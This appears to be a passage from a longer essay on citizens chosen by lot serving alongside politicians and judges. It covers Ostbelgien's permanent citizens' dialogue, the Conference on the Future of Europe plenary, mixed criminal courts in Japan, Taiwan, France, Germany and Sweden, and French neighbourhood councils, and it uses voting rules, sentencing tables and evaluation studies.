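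The housing assembly heard from politicians earlier, exchanging views with the parliamentary working group at the fifth of its six meetings. Gebauer, Niessen and colleagues (2022), in *Beobachtungsbericht zur dritten Bürgerversammlung des Permanenten Bürgerdialogs in Ostbelgien*, found that this helped the citizens state their priorities, and that the citizens kept their own recommendations. When the committees replied some months later, the citizens were mostly impressed. The observers think the earlier contact probably contributed to this.

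MPs have become more open about the dialogue's limits. In the debate on the assembly on integrating immigrants, BRF quotes José Grommes of the regional party ProDG saying that the dialogue was a serious democratic process and not just a request programme. Mechtilde Neuens, a Socialist MP who had taken part in the dialogue, agreed that politicians could not carry out every recommendation.

### Experts, secretary and moderator

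Keeping MPs out of the assemblies removes the kind of domination seen in the Korsholm transcripts, but officials still supply much of the citizens' information. The housing assembly's main witnesses were a ministry employee, the head of the local public housing company and two mayors. The assembly chose them from a list that the permanent secretary had prepared. Experts in the inclusion assembly included service managers and ministry officials, and some speakers said only positive things about their own work. The citizens sometimes questioned them sharply, and some asked to hear from more people with direct experience, but time ran out.

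Observers of the first two assemblies noticed that members relied heavily on the secretary and the moderator. When the care and inclusion assemblies resumed after pandemic breaks, the moderator summarised progress and set the agenda on that basis. Gebauer and colleagues report that these summaries focused on the experts' points and generally left out the citizens'. They do not suggest that the moderator meant to favour anyone. Still, parliament's record of replies would not show that an idea had been lost in this way.

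The housing assembly had a new moderator, who began with the members' own experiences and with people affected by housing problems. The moderator also collected the citizens' questions and sent them to the experts ahead of their talks. This simple change put the citizens' concerns before the officials' presentations.

A lack of information also gave politicians easy reasons to reject recommendations. The first two assemblies had no briefing on the region's powers or existing policies, and politicians replied to nine of their recommendations that the measure already existed. In the housing assembly, by contrast, one working group learned before MPs could tell it that services for the problems it had identified already existed but were poorly advertised, and it disbanded.

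Vague recommendations posed a similar problem. Velghe and colleagues write that organisers now encourage citizens to explain the reasons behind each proposal, so that lawmakers can use the idea even if they cannot use the wording. This makes some badly drafted proposals usable, but it also gives MPs more freedom to decide what the citizens meant, so it works best if council members are still there to object.

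### Drop-out and tired council members

The inclusion assembly started with 24 members, and 22 came to the second session. Only 13 came to the third and 14 to the last, mostly because of the pandemic. Of those 14, one was under 25 and four were between 25 and 55. The decree allows a vote only if four fifths of the members are present. If that was measured against the original 24, a vote needed 20 people, so the 14 who came could adopt recommendations only by consensus.

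Members adopted 31 proposals, partly because they did not want to discard the contributions of absent colleagues. So few people had little chance to examine so many proposals, which may explain some of the refusals. The organisers drew 30 people for the housing assembly. Attendance still fell from 27 to 18, though fewer members left for good, and a working group on the role of municipalities ended for lack of people. The eighth assembly, on land use, also started with about 30, according to BRF's *Achte Bürgerversammlung startet*.

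The council has a harder job because its work never ends. Members had to follow up the care and inclusion recommendations at the same time and felt overwhelmed, so they decided to hold only one assembly a year. The decree did not explain how they should monitor politicians between the public meetings, and they relied on the secretary, who suggested keeping a tracker for the recommendations. Even without pressure, an exhausted council can easily come to accept parliament's account of its own progress.

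Replacing a third of the council means finding eight new members each time, from a pool of former assembly members that grows by about 30 a year. Gebauer and colleagues saw that those who went on to the council had done their own research during an assembly. That probably makes the council less typical of the public whose agenda it sets.

The dialogue has continued through an election and a change of government. Velghe and colleagues attribute this to the decree, which makes the assemblies compulsory, unlike the Brussels and Walloon committees. BRF's *13 Empfehlungen* reports that the eighth assembly handed over 13 recommendations in November 2026 and will discuss them with MPs on 14 December.

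Niessen and colleagues have proposed testing a version closer to a mixed body. Citizens would meet alone for the first two or three weekends to hear experts and set their priorities, and MPs would then join the assembly. The MPs could raise objections while the citizens still had time to answer them or rewrite a proposal. But the MPs would be responding before the citizens had finished their text, so it would be harder to tell who had changed it.

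## The Conference on the Future of Europe: citizens as a quarter of the plenary

In Ostbelgien, citizens finish their recommendations before politicians answer them. The EU's Conference on the Future of Europe, which ran from May 2021 to May 2022, started in much the same way, but some of its citizens then joined a large plenary, where they had to turn the recommendations into joint proposals with politicians. Lottery members were a clear minority there, unlike in Ireland's Convention or the Brussels committees.

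The European Parliament, the Council and the European Commission ran the Conference as equal partners. Voters directly elect the Parliament's members (MEPs), the Council represents the governments of the 27 member states, and the Commission proposes EU laws. According to *Report on the Conference on the Future of Europe* (Fossum, Góra and colleagues, 2026), some saw the Conference as a way to reform the EU and others as a way to involve citizens. The institutions promised only to listen and to follow up on the recommendations within their existing powers.

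### Four panels and 80 delegates

The Conference on the Future of Europe's *Report on the Final Outcome* (2022) explains how polling institutes in the 27 EU countries recruited about 800 people, mostly by random telephone calls. The organisers balanced the group by sex, age, origin, social background and education, and gave a third of the places to people aged 16 to 24. They split the recruits into four panels of about 200, each with two or three broad themes. One panel covered democracy, rights, the rule of law and security.

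Each panel met for three weekends, the second online. Politicians had no seats at this stage. Members worked in subgroups of 12 to 14 people, with interpretation between four or five languages, and wrote recommendations that needed 70 per cent of the whole panel's votes to pass. The panels adopted 178 in all.

Each panel then sent 20 delegates to the plenary. The organisers drew them by lot from panel members who volunteered, so the delegates had volunteered twice, first for the panel and then for six more weekends. A second round of volunteering probably favours people who already like politics. In Missions Publiques' *Towards the plenary of the Conference on the Future of Europe*, a 20-year-old Polish delegate from an art school compares himself with fellow delegates who study politics or law.

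The draw took place at the first weekend, before the panels had written anything. Delegates might therefore have to defend a text they had voted against, since a recommendation could pass with 30 per cent opposed. They also had to defend texts they had not worked on. Each panel had 15 subgroups, and if its 20 delegates were drawn at random from the whole panel, three or four subgroups probably had nobody in the plenary. The rules required delegates to present and debate the panels' results, but did not specify whether they could agree to changes on the panels' behalf.

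### The plenary's seats

The rules of procedure of the Conference on the Future of Europe divide the seats as follows.

| Group | Seats | Did a proposal need its agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | 108 | Yes |
| National parliaments | 108 | Yes |
| Council (national governments) | 54 | Yes |
| European Commission | 3 | Yes |
| Citizens | 108 | No |
| Regional and local politicians and EU advisory committees | 48 | No |
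| Employers, trade unions and civil society | 20 | No |
| Total | 449 | |

Citizens had 24 per cent of the seats, but only the 80 seats for panel delegates, or 18 per cent of the plenary, were certain to go to people chosen by lottery. Another 27 went to representatives of national events or national citizens' panels, one from each member state. Only six countries had held a national panel, and the rules did not require a lottery for any of the 27. The remaining seat was reserved for the president of the European Youth Forum.

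### Whose agreement counted

The institutions argued about the plenary's powers until 7 May 2021, when the co-chairs settled the matter two days before the opening event. According to Agence Europe's *Agreement on role and composition of plenary assembly of Conference on Europe*, the talks had stalled over how much say the plenary should have in the recommendations.

Under their agreement, the plenary put forward proposals by consensus, defined in a footnote as agreement among at least the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the national parliaments. If citizens clearly disagreed, the final report should record their position. The Commission could therefore block a proposal with its three seats, but 108 united citizens could only have their objection recorded. No one had to respond to that objection, whereas in Brussels, MPs who overrule the citizens must give their reasons.

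An executive board of nine people, three from each institution, then drew up the report. It also proposed the plenary's agendas. The rules listed parliamentary, regional and business representatives among the board's possible observers, but no citizens.

After the plenary of January 2022, 46 members, including 25 MEPs and 11 of the 80 panel delegates, wrote to the chairs to complain that nobody had explained how the recommendations would become final proposals. They also asked for public votes by all members alongside the consensus rule. Democracy International, which campaigns for direct democracy, published the letter. The plenary still adopted its proposals by consensus, so it is hard to tell which members wanted a text changed and which only accepted the change.

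### Preparing and drafting

Nine working groups did most of the drafting. Each had 12 MEPs, 12 members of national parliaments, six government representatives and about ten others, three of them from the national events or panels. Panel delegates also joined the groups that covered their panel's themes. If they were spread evenly, they made up about a fifth of the group on democracy but only a seventh of the group on digital policy, because the panel that covered digital policy had to divide its delegates among three groups.

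Each group's chair and spokesperson together oversaw the draft proposals and presented the results to the plenary. The spokesperson was always a panel delegate, so one lottery member in each group had a formal role in the drafting. But the secretariat, whose staff came from the three institutions, helped write the drafts and prepared the record of each meeting under the chair's guidance. Some of the same staff also supported the citizens. There is no evidence that they steered anyone, but a delegate unsure whether to resist a change had to seek advice from people whose employers might want the change.

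The citizen delegates also had little time. Two of the four panels finished in February 2022 and presented their recommendations to the plenary on 11 and 12 March. The working groups held their last meetings four weeks later, on 8 April. The rules allowed organisers to send plenary papers as little as seven working days in advance. MEPs employ assistants to read such papers, but the delegates had to fit the reading around work or study.

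Language seems to have been a smaller problem. Members could speak any of the EU's 24 official languages in the plenary. An observer of an EU citizens' panel found in DemocracyNext's *Does Multilingualism in Citizens’ Assemblies Work?* that people can make decisions together while speaking different languages. But everyone on a panel starts from the same position, and it is harder to amend a legal or political text in translation beside people who do this for a living.

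### How the delegates fared

Most accounts of the mixed stage come from people with a stake in it. *Conference on the Future of Europe*, by Missions Publiques, an organisation that specialises in citizen participation, reports that delegates learned how the Parliament works, and that combining their experience of daily life with the politicians' knowledge of legislation improved the proposals. In their closing statement, the delegates said they felt listened to, but added, "We did not always get an answer to our questions."

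Independent evaluation has focused on the panels. Technopolis Group's *Study on the Citizens Panels* (2024) found that they delivered recommendations to the plenary on time despite the pandemic, but this doesn't show how delegates fared once there. No one appears to have published a count of who spoke in the plenary, though Korsholm's transcripts showed that such a count can add a lot to what participants report.

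The plenary's size limited everyone's speaking time. With 449 members, one round of two-minute speeches would have taken 15 hours. The organisers set aside time for citizens' feedback and allowed spontaneous questions, so delegates did not have to compete for every minute. Even so, the working groups, with about 50 people each, were a better place to change a text.

The delegates' link with their panels was weak. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *High Level Advisory Group Report* records that an expert group proposed halfway through the Conference that the panels should deliberate again and engage with the plenary. Instead, the delegates met their fellow panellists online on 23 April to explain what had happened to the recommendations and hear their views, after the working groups had finished and six days before the final plenary. The Brussels Times' opinion article *A citizens’ Europe* also criticised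 the connection between panels and plenary as not transparent enough.

### What happened to the recommendations

The Carnegie Endowment (2022), an American think tank, describes several stages at which recommendations could be dropped: the working groups chose among the panels' recommendations, the plenary could choose among those the groups passed on, the executive board could choose again, and national governments would probably do the same afterwards. According to Bürgerrat's *Randomly selected citizens discussed EU*, the working groups' reports took account of most of the 178 recommendations. But a recommendation could count as taken into account even if it had lost its most demanding part. Readers can trace some recommendations from panel to proposal through the endnotes of the Conference's final report.

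The democracy panel's request on **unanimous voting** reached the final text almost word for word. A single government can block an EU decision on matters such as foreign policy, and the panel asked the EU to reassess this rule while protecting small countries. The final text also includes a firmer demand that governments decide by a large majority instead of unanimously on everything except admitting new members and changing the EU's fundamental principles. The endnotes trace this demand to the panel on the EU's role in the world.

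Citizens had a powerful ally on this issue in the European Parliament. Fossum and colleagues note that the Parliament itself wants changes to the EU's treaties. The recommendation's survival shows that delegates and MEPs could agree, but not that the delegates would have succeeded if the MEPs had opposed them.

The final proposal for regular citizens' assemblies was weaker than the democracy panel's version. The panel wanted an assembly every 12 to 18 months under a compulsory law, with politicians committed to the results and obliged to justify any rejection. The final proposal kept the legal basis, the random selection and the duty to justify, but it replaced the fixed interval with "periodically" and dropped the commitment by politicians. It also included a new reminder that the EU is founded on representative democracy and that voters give their representatives a clear mandate. According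 to an endnote, this addition came from a change made in the working group.

The same panel's proposal for EU-wide referendums on exceptionally important questions lost the requirement that the result be legally binding. This may not have been capture, since the citizens' own representatives wanted such referendums used with care, according to the report. Delegates may have changed their minds after hearing the objections, or settled for what they could get.

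The panel on the economy, social justice and education recommended that the EU support palliative care and assisted death under a set of rules. No measure or endnote in the final report refers to this recommendation, although the neighbouring ones on care for older people and social housing reappear. Laws on euthanasia differ sharply between member states, which may explain the omission. The report contains no explanation, so the panel's members could not tell whether someone had rejected the idea or nobody had taken it up.

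One measure was that the European Parliament should decide on the EU's budget, a power it shares with the Council. The endnote cites only contributions to the Conference's online platform. Citizens in the plenary objected that the measure came from no European or national panel and that the working group had not discussed it enough, but they took no position on whether it was a good idea. The Council also objected, because the measure did not come from the citizens, but it stayed in the text.

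This was the only time the citizens formally recorded a diverging position. Their dissent made the measure's origin public, but the measure stayed in. The episode also shows how loose the consensus was. The Council's agreement was supposed to be necessary, yet its objection appears in a footnote to a measure it had formally let through. Its representatives had declined to comment on the substance of any proposal, so the governments could let the plenary finish and disagree later.

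Other additions drew less attention. Of the 21 measures in the proposal on competitiveness, eight cite only discussions in the working group or plenary, and just one cites a European citizens' panel. The eight include a "competitiveness check" for new EU policies. Three employers' organisations had presented their priorities in the working groups and plenary, but the report doesn't name who suggested the check. Citizens accepted all eight measures, perhaps because they agreed with them or because there were too many to examine closely.

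### The institutions' defence

The institutions had a reasonable case for keeping the final decision, since voters can remove MEPs and national governments but not people chosen by lot. The institutions had also never promised that citizens would decide, and the delegates endorsed every proposal except the budget measure. That endorsement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the delegates were voting on a single package that contained most of what the panels had asked for, and rejecting it would have put their own recommendations at risk.

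Politicians outside the plenary mostly took the same view of the citizens' role. Borońska-Hryniewiecka and Kotýnek Krotký (2026), in *Consulting Citizens?*, examined debates in the European Parliament and several national parliaments between 2020 and 2023. Most speakers welcomed citizen participation as long as it remained advisory, with no significant difference between MEPs and national MPs. Greens, the radical left and some liberals went further and supported binding deliberation. Some Eurosceptic and far-right politicians also called for more power for the people, but through referendums, and they distrusted forums organised by the EU.

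Fossum and colleagues conclude that the Conference was more a consultation than full participation in decisions, since citizens had to trust the institutions to act on what they heard. This is fair, but the plenary's lottery members had to do more than they would in a consultation. They had to negotiate the wording and support a result they could not block.

### What became of the proposals

The 49 final proposals have had little effect on the EU's basic rules. According to Borońska-Hryniewiecka and Kotýnek Krotký, writing in May 2026, national governments have declined to begin treaty reform, although the European Parliament asked them to. This has stalled the proposal on unanimous voting, which would take away national vetoes. Any government can block that proposal, because changing the treaties requires the consent of every member state.

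The Commission took up the part it could carry out by itself, announcing a new generation of citizens' panels to meet before important legislative proposals. It held three between December 2022 and May 2023. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Assessing the European Citizens' Panels* (2023) lists their topics as food waste, virtual worlds and learning mobility, which were much narrower than the Conference's themes. The panels have since become permanent, which partly meets the citizens' request for regular assemblies. But the Commission largely decides for itself what to do with the results, and the panels have little connection with parliaments.

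Borońska-Hryniewiecka and Kotýnek Krotký suggest bringing MEPs and national MPs into transnational citizens' assemblies, or holding the panels in national parliaments. A new mixed assembly would have to decide whose agreement its final text needs, the question that stalled the talks in May 2021.

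## Criminal courts where citizens drawn by lot decide with professional judges

Citizens in the Conference's plenary could record an objection to a proposal but not stop it. In a mixed criminal court, citizens vote on whether a defendant goes to prison, and the vote binds the state. According to Marder (2024), almost two-thirds of countries rely on lay people to decide criminal cases. Hans distinguishes juries, which consist only of lay people, from mixed courts, where lay people and professional judges decide together. Japan, Taiwan and France draw their citizens by lot, while Germany and Sweden choose lay judges in other ways. These courts decide enough cases for researchers to count results, which was not possible with the one-off assemblies.

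### How Japan fills the seats

Japan started using these mixed courts in May 2009. Citizens take part in trials for crimes that carry the death penalty or life imprisonment, and for intentional crimes that killed someone. As *Citizen Participation in Criminal Trials* describes, six people drawn at random from the electoral roll normally sit with three professional judges, and the nine decide both guilt and sentence. A panel of four citizens and one judge can hear a case if nobody contests the charge.

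Service is compulsory, and courts can excuse people only on grounds recognised by law, though they apply those grounds generously. The Supreme Court of Japan's running statistics on these trials, *裁判員裁判の実施状況について*, record 97,958 people drawn as candidates in 2025. Courts excused 67.6 per cent of them, up from 53.1 per cent in 2009, and 22 per cent came to court on selection day. That turnout is still well above the 4 per cent or so who typically accept an invitation to a citizens' assembly. The duty was already unpopular in April 2009, when 79 per cent of adults did not want to serve, according to *Early Returns from Japan’s New Criminal Trials*.

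The citizens on the panels look fairly typical of the population, even without quotas. Between 2009 and 2018, 43 per cent were women, compared with 49 per cent of the population aged 20 to 69, and people in regular employment were somewhat over-represented. Lay judges serve in only one case, while the professional judges, who also chair the discussion and explain the law, go on to the next case with six new citizens.

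### What the voting rules allow

A Japanese panel has three judges and six citizens, and a conviction requires five votes, including at least one from a judge and one from a citizen. If all six citizens vote to convict and all three judges vote to acquit, the defendant is therefore acquitted. The three judges need two citizens' votes to convict, so five citizens can secure an acquittal even if all three judges disagree.

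The same asymmetry applies to sentences, which united citizens can lower against the judges' wishes but cannot raise. If no sentence has a valid majority, the court starts with the votes for the harshest proposal and adds those for the next harshest until it has five, including a judge's and a citizen's. It then imposes the mildest sentence in that group. Suppose the six citizens want twelve years and the three judges want eight. The six votes for twelve years include no judge's, so the sentence is eight years. If the judges want twelve years and the citizens want eight, the three votes for twelve are too few, and the sentence is again eight years.

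Taiwan also seats six citizens with three judges, but requires more agreement. According to the International Association of Judges' *The judicial practice of citizen judge system* (2023), a conviction needs two-thirds of the panel and a sentence a simple majority. Each majority must include at least one citizen and one judge. About 53 per cent of prospective citizen judges turn up. The panels first tried intentional crimes that caused a death. Euroview reported plans to extend them in January 2026 to crimes carrying sentences of ten years or more.

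France's assize court, which tries the most serious crimes, has three judges and six jurors drawn from the electoral roll, or nine jurors on appeal, according to the Université de Rouen's *Que va changer la généralisation des cours criminelles départementales*. A conviction at first instance needs seven of the nine votes, so it must have the support of at least four of the six jurors and at least one judge.

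| Court | Lay members and judges | Votes to convict | Lay votes the judges need | Lay votes that block a conviction | Can lay members convict alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 6 and 3 | 5, including one of each | 2 | 5 | No |
| Taiwan | 6 and 3 | 6, including one of each | 3 | 4 | No |
| France, assize court | 6 and 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 | No |
| France, trial scheme of 2012–2013 | 2 and 3 | 3 | 0 | Not possible | No |
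| Germany, usual mixed court | 2 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Sweden, district court | 3 and 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Yes |

French jurors thus have the strongest position of the three groups chosen by lot, but they now hear far fewer cases. Since 2023, departmental criminal courts, made up of five professional judges and no jurors, have tried most crimes punishable by fifteen or twenty years in prison, chiefly rape. Parliament wanted quicker trials and hoped that prosecutors would stop downgrading rapes to lesser offences to avoid the slow assize court. The generous voting rule protects jurors' influence only in the cases they hear, so the reform could reduce their role without judges dominating them.

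### What changed in Japan after 2009

Conviction rates are a poor measure of lay judges' independence. By the end of 2025 Japan's mixed courts had convicted 17,349 defendants and acquitted 176, an acquittal rate of 1 per cent. The 97 per cent conviction rate in *Japan Marks 10 Years Since Start of Lay Judge System* (2019) also includes cases that ended without a verdict. But judges sitting alone had also convicted more than 99 per cent of defendants, since Japanese prosecutors rarely bring a case they might lose. If almost every defendant is plainly guilty, lay judges will vote the same way whether they think independently or defer to the professional judges.

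Sentencing leaves more room for disagreement, and sentences did change. The Supreme Court of Japan's *図表編*, the tables that accompany its ten-year review, gives the sentences for eight groups of offences. The table below converts these to percentages and compares judge-only trials from April 2008 to March 2012 with mixed trials from June 2012 to December 2018. The judge-only period extends past the start of the new system because judges continued to try older cases alone.

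| Offence | Suspended sentence, judges only | Suspended sentence, mixed | Over five years, judges only | Over five years, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rape causing injury or death | 6% | 4% | 54% | 78% |
| Injury causing death | 11% | 12% | 43% | 57% |
| Robbery causing injury | 8% | 12% | 52% | 57% |
| Attempted murder | 30% | 36% | 38% | 38% |
| Murder | 5% | 8% | 85% | 80% |
| Arson of an occupied building | 25% | 40% | 30% | 25% |
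| Indecent assault causing injury or death | 42% | 42% | 17% | 15% |
| Smuggling or making stimulants | 0% | 0% | 93% | 97% |

"Over five years" includes life imprisonment and the death penalty. The changes for rape and arson are far too large to be chance, and they go in opposite directions, so citizens did not make Japanese courts uniformly harsher. They seem to have thought that judges had been treating some crimes too lightly and others too seriously. They also wanted more supervision of offenders who were spared prison. Courts ordered probation in 35 per cent of suspended sentences when judges sat alone, and in 55 per cent after citizens joined them.

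This is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and other things also changed. A 2017 reform raised the minimum sentence for rape, but it can't be the main cause, because 76 per cent of rape sentences in mixed trials already exceeded five years by May 2012. Attitudes to sexual violence may have been changing among judges as well as the public. Prosecutors may also have kept borderline cases away from lay judges by charging a lesser offence, which would leave a more serious set of cases for mixed trials.

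Under the voting rule, citizens could have forced the suspended sentences for arson on reluctant judges, but each of the longer sentences for rape needed the support of at least one judge. Either the citizens persuaded some judges, or some judges had privately thought the old sentences too short and now had citizens who agreed with them.

### How far the appeal courts gave way

Professional judges can still overrule mixed courts on appeal, where no citizens sit. The Supreme Court of Japan's ten-year review, *裁判員制度１０年の総括報告書* (2019), reports that appeal courts overturned 17.6 per cent of judge-only decisions in 2006–2008 but 10.9 per cent of mixed decisions between June 2012 and the end of 2018. Reversals because the sentence was wrong fell from 5.3 to 1.4 per cent, accounting for more than half of the overall drop. Reversals for errors of fact hardly changed, from 2.6 to 2.2 per cent.

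The appeal judges had changed their own standard, so this doesn't show that mixed panels make better decisions. Before 2009 they had agreed to respect decisions that citizens had helped to make, and in 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that, to reject a finding of fact, an appeal court must show specifically why it defies logic or experience. The citizens' presence therefore gave the trial courts some protection on appeal, whatever the citizens had contributed to the discussion.

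In 2014 Japan's Supreme Court reduced the sentences of a couple convicted of killing their infant daughter to ten and eight years. A mixed panel had given them fifteen years each, though prosecutors had asked for ten. The court ruled that mixed panels must be fair in relation to other trials and start from the general pattern of past sentences. The rate of reversals rose to 15.9 per cent in 2015 before settling at around 12 per cent, according to yearly figures in the court's *最高裁判所説明資料*.

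Judges now begin the discussion of a sentence by searching a database of earlier cases of the same type. The panel places the crime within the range of those sentences, then adjusts for the defendant's circumstances. This is reasonable, since two people who commit the same crime should not get very different sentences because of who happened to be on the panel. But it also means that citizens argue within limits that earlier courts set. A lay judge who thinks the whole range is too low has to say so to three professionals who have just presented it as the legal standard of fairness.

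### Speaking freely

Before the first trial, Weber and other writers discussed the fear that judges would press citizens into agreement. Lay judges report little such pressure. The courts ask them about the atmosphere after each trial. In 2018, 79.5 per cent said it was easy to speak, 18.3 per cent called the atmosphere average and 1.5 per cent said it was difficult to speak. The share who found it easy had fallen from 83.1 per cent in 2009 to 74 per cent in 2012 before recovering. About three quarters consistently said they had discussed the case enough.

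The Supreme Court of Japan itself warns that people tend to speak well of judges they have just worked with. The question also concerns atmosphere, and a courteous, patient judge can steer a discussion effectively.

The length of deliberations does not settle the matter either. The average almost doubled, from 397 minutes in 2009 to 778 in 2018. The Supreme Court suggests that judges now allow more time because former lay judges said they were rushed. Kamei (2019), in *Has the Lay Judge System Changed Criminal Procedure?*, accepts that citizens need enough time but worries that long deliberations burden them and defendants, and that discussions may stray from the issues that decide the case.

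The ten-year review describes study groups in which judges asked whether they had been fitting citizens' opinions into lawyers' existing categories without noticing that this might be a problem. For example, a lay judge might say that a man who fetched a knife before his attacker arrived was frightened, not looking for a fight. A professional judge may translate this into the legal test for self-defence and drop the part that doesn't fit, while the citizen may still feel understood. The Supreme Court's remedy is for judges to give citizens more room in applying a legal test, and sometimes to rebuild the test.

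Outsiders can't check how often this happens, because lay judges must keep the deliberations secret for life and the courts don't publish individual votes. In Brussels, by contrast, anyone can compare the citizens' votes with the MPs' votes.

Mock trials partly get around the secrecy of deliberations, since observers can sit in the room and several panels can hear the same evidence. *Lay Participation in Taiwan* draws on observations of mock trials held after the Judicial Yuan, Taiwan's highest judicial authority, proposed lay participation in 2012 to regain public trust following an outcry over lenient judgments in child abuse cases. Observers can record who speaks first, whom the citizens address and whether the judges reveal their own view early. They learn less about deference, because no real defendant's fate is at stake, so citizens risk nothing by contradicting the judge and have little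 reason to do so. The judges also know that they are being observed.

### Persuasion, deference and easy cases

Agreement with the judges may reflect persuasion or deference, as in any mixed body, but in a trial it may also mean that the evidence left no doubt. Easy cases can be separated from persuasion and deference by considering how often lay members and judges initially disagree and how often the lay members then prevail. If they disagree in a share *d* of cases, and the lay members prevail in a share *w* of those, then lay members change the result in *d* × *w* of all cases. A low share of changed results therefore does not by itself show that lay members are obedient. They would change one result in a hundred if they disagreed in 5 per cent of cases and prevailed in 20 per cent of those, but also if they disagreed in 2 per cent and prevailed in half.

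The usual German mixed court has one professional judge and two lay judges, who have almost the same rights in the hearing as the professional (Machura, 2016). Local committees select the lay judges for terms of several years, rather than by lottery. The two lay judges can outvote the professional on guilt and on the sentence, which no panel of citizens in Japan, Taiwan or France can do. Even so, *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Courts* (Casper and Zeisel, 1972), which asked professional judges about individual trials, found that lay judges seldom changed a verdict and changed sentences somewhat more often. A majority of seats therefore does not guarantee citizens much influence over the outcome.

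Part of the explanation is that most cases are easy. The judges' accounts may also understate the lay judges' influence, because a judge who changed their mind after a lay judge's question may remember the idea as their own. A lay judge who kept quiet about a doubt would not be recorded as disagreeing. Serving for years could help lay judges recognise weak arguments, or get them used to agreeing with a colleague they see regularly. A count of changed verdicts can't be used to distinguish these effects.

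A French scheme made it possible to compare courts with and without citizens. For sixteen months from January 2012, two citizens joined three judges in some criminal trials in the regions of Dijon and Toulouse. The citizens had to be a minority because France's Constitutional Council had ruled in 2011 that professionals must outnumber lay judges in ordinary criminal courts (legal commentary on mafr.fr, 2011). Here citizens joined officials, the reverse of the Turku comparison. The economist Arnaud Philippe compared how results changed in these courts with how they changed in similar courts and for offences outside the scheme. He found no major change in the chance of conviction or in sentences. In an official audit, *L'expérimentation des citoyens assesseurs*, the senior prosecutors Salvat and Boccon-Gibod (2013) also noticed no change in the courts' decisions.

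Philippe takes this as strong evidence that judges and citizens don't disagree much once they face a real defendant. The voting rule makes that conclusion hard to accept in full. Three judges who agreed could always outvote the two citizens, so the same null result would appear if the citizens had disagreed and lost every time. This is one of the few cases where members chosen by lot have binding votes but are a true minority. In Japan, where citizens hold two thirds of the votes, sentences did change, though the crimes tried there are much more serious.

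Sweden also doesn't choose its lay judges by lot, but it offers a cleaner test of their influence. Political parties nominate the lay judges, called *nämndemän*, and three of them sit with one professional judge. The court in Gothenburg assigns them to cases at random. *Politics in the Courtroom* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2015) found that verdicts there depended on which parties' nominees were on the panel, which would not happen if lay judges merely followed the professional or if every case were easy. Convictions of young defendants and of people with distinctly Arabic-sounding names rose substantially when a member of the far-right Sweden Democrats was on the panel. Convictions in cases with female victims rose when the Left Party was represented. The study covers more than 950 cases of crimes against the person from 2009 to 2012, according to Cision's *Lay judges’ political affiliations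 affect verdicts in Swedish criminal cases*.

Swedish judgments also record dissenting votes, so Anwar and colleagues could study how lay judges affected one another. Sometimes a lay judge influenced the votes of close colleagues enough to change the verdict, which they call a sway effect. At other times a lay judge whose vote could no longer change the outcome switched sides to make the decision unanimous, which they call dissent aversion. Dissent aversion makes panels look more united without changing any result, and it may well be more common in a country where votes stay secret and a panel of strangers wants to part on good terms.

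The Swedish results do not favor lay influence, because the lay judges' effect on verdicts came partly from prejudice. A lottery would not keep prejudiced people off the bench, but political parties would no longer choose the lay judges, and a panel of six would make any one of them easier to outvote.

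## Small advisory committees: French neighbourhood councils and research ethics boards

Unlike lay judges, whose votes bind the state, members of a small advisory committee can only give an opinion, often to the people who provide its meeting room and write its minutes. France has more than a thousand such committees because a 2014 law requires a citizens' council (*conseil citoyen*) in each of some 1,500 "priority neighbourhoods", which the state identifies by their low incomes. On paper a council has about 19 members, closer to the size of a company board than a citizens' assembly.

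Residents drawn by lot must hold at least half the seats, and representatives of local associations and businesses hold the rest. These representatives sit because of the organisation they belong to, much as official members do, but the law bars anyone from joining as an elected politician or public employee. The council also sends delegates to the committees that manage the "city contract", the agreement by which the state and local authorities plan their work in the neighbourhood. On those committees, residents sit with mayors, state officials and social landlords.

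### Filling the seats

The fullest account is *Démocratie participative et quartiers prioritaires*, a review by Casillo and Rousseaux for France's national commission on public debate, of which Casillo was vice-president. It combines a 2018 survey of town hall staff about 760 councils with interviews of 258 people in 23 towns, including 119 members of 42 councils. Staff described how 664 councils had found their resident members.

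| How the council found its residents | Councils | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Call for volunteers, no draw | 253 | 38% |
| Draw from administrative lists plus a call for volunteers | 182 | 27% |
| Draw from a list of volunteers | 133 | 20% |
| Draw from administrative lists only | 45 | 7% |
| Other methods | 51 | 8% |

Most councils mix lottery members with volunteers or have no lottery members. Of the councils that used a lottery, 44 per cent relied on electoral rolls, which leave out minors and most foreign residents. Foreigners make up 17 per cent of the population in these neighbourhoods.

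Bachir and Lefebvre (2019), in *La fabrique des publics de la participation*, followed the recruitment of neighbourhood council members in Amiens and Lille. In both cities the draw produced too few members. The law required the cities to have councils, so the recruiters filled the seats by knocking on doors. Lille's recruiter said that the vague rules left some room for manoeuvre. Door-knocking may reach people who ignore official letters, but it also lets the recruiter decide which doors to try and how hard to press. In Amiens a senior state official and local politicians ran the process. Lille delegated it to a city-funded association close to the city's Socialist majority.

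Council members were older and better educated than the residents of their neighbourhoods. According to a state agency's review, *Les démarches participatives dans les quartiers prioritaires* (Chapet, Boucherak and colleagues, 2023), people under 25 made up 8 per cent of resident members in 2016 but 39 per cent of the population of these areas. Some young people were put off because the prefect, the state's local representative, names members by formal order, which they saw as a long official commitment.

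The two reviews disagree about drawing names from a list of volunteers. Casillo and Rousseaux object that it turns willing people away when councils are short of members. Chapet and colleagues think volunteers are more likely to stay. Both points are reasonable, but a council that relies on volunteers for its numbers will hear less from people who never volunteer, and the law introduced the draw to reach them.

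### Members who left

Town hall staff supplied the figure of 19 members, 12 of them residents. Casillo and Rousseaux concluded from their interviews that ten, or sometimes fewer, was more realistic. Staff had often copied the number from the prefect's order, which one state official thought was out of date as soon as it appeared.

A fifth of the councils had lost more than five resident members, while only 5 per cent had lost that many members from associations and businesses. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a council with 12 residents and seven other members would have to lose six of the seven others to be counted. The survey also doesn't separate residents drawn by lot from volunteers. The evidence that lottery members left sooner comes from a workshop in October 2018, where 80 council members discussed the review's findings. They should know who left, but the workshop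 didn't include the people who had left.

Members gave similar reasons for leaving. They rarely heard what the town hall had done with their work, and officials often wanted a charter and a legal status before the council had done anything. Using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between leaving an organisation and protesting inside it, Casillo and Rousseaux found that dissatisfied members mostly left. These departures make influence harder to measure, because a council that has lost its frustrated members will look more content with the town hall even if nobody has changed their mind.

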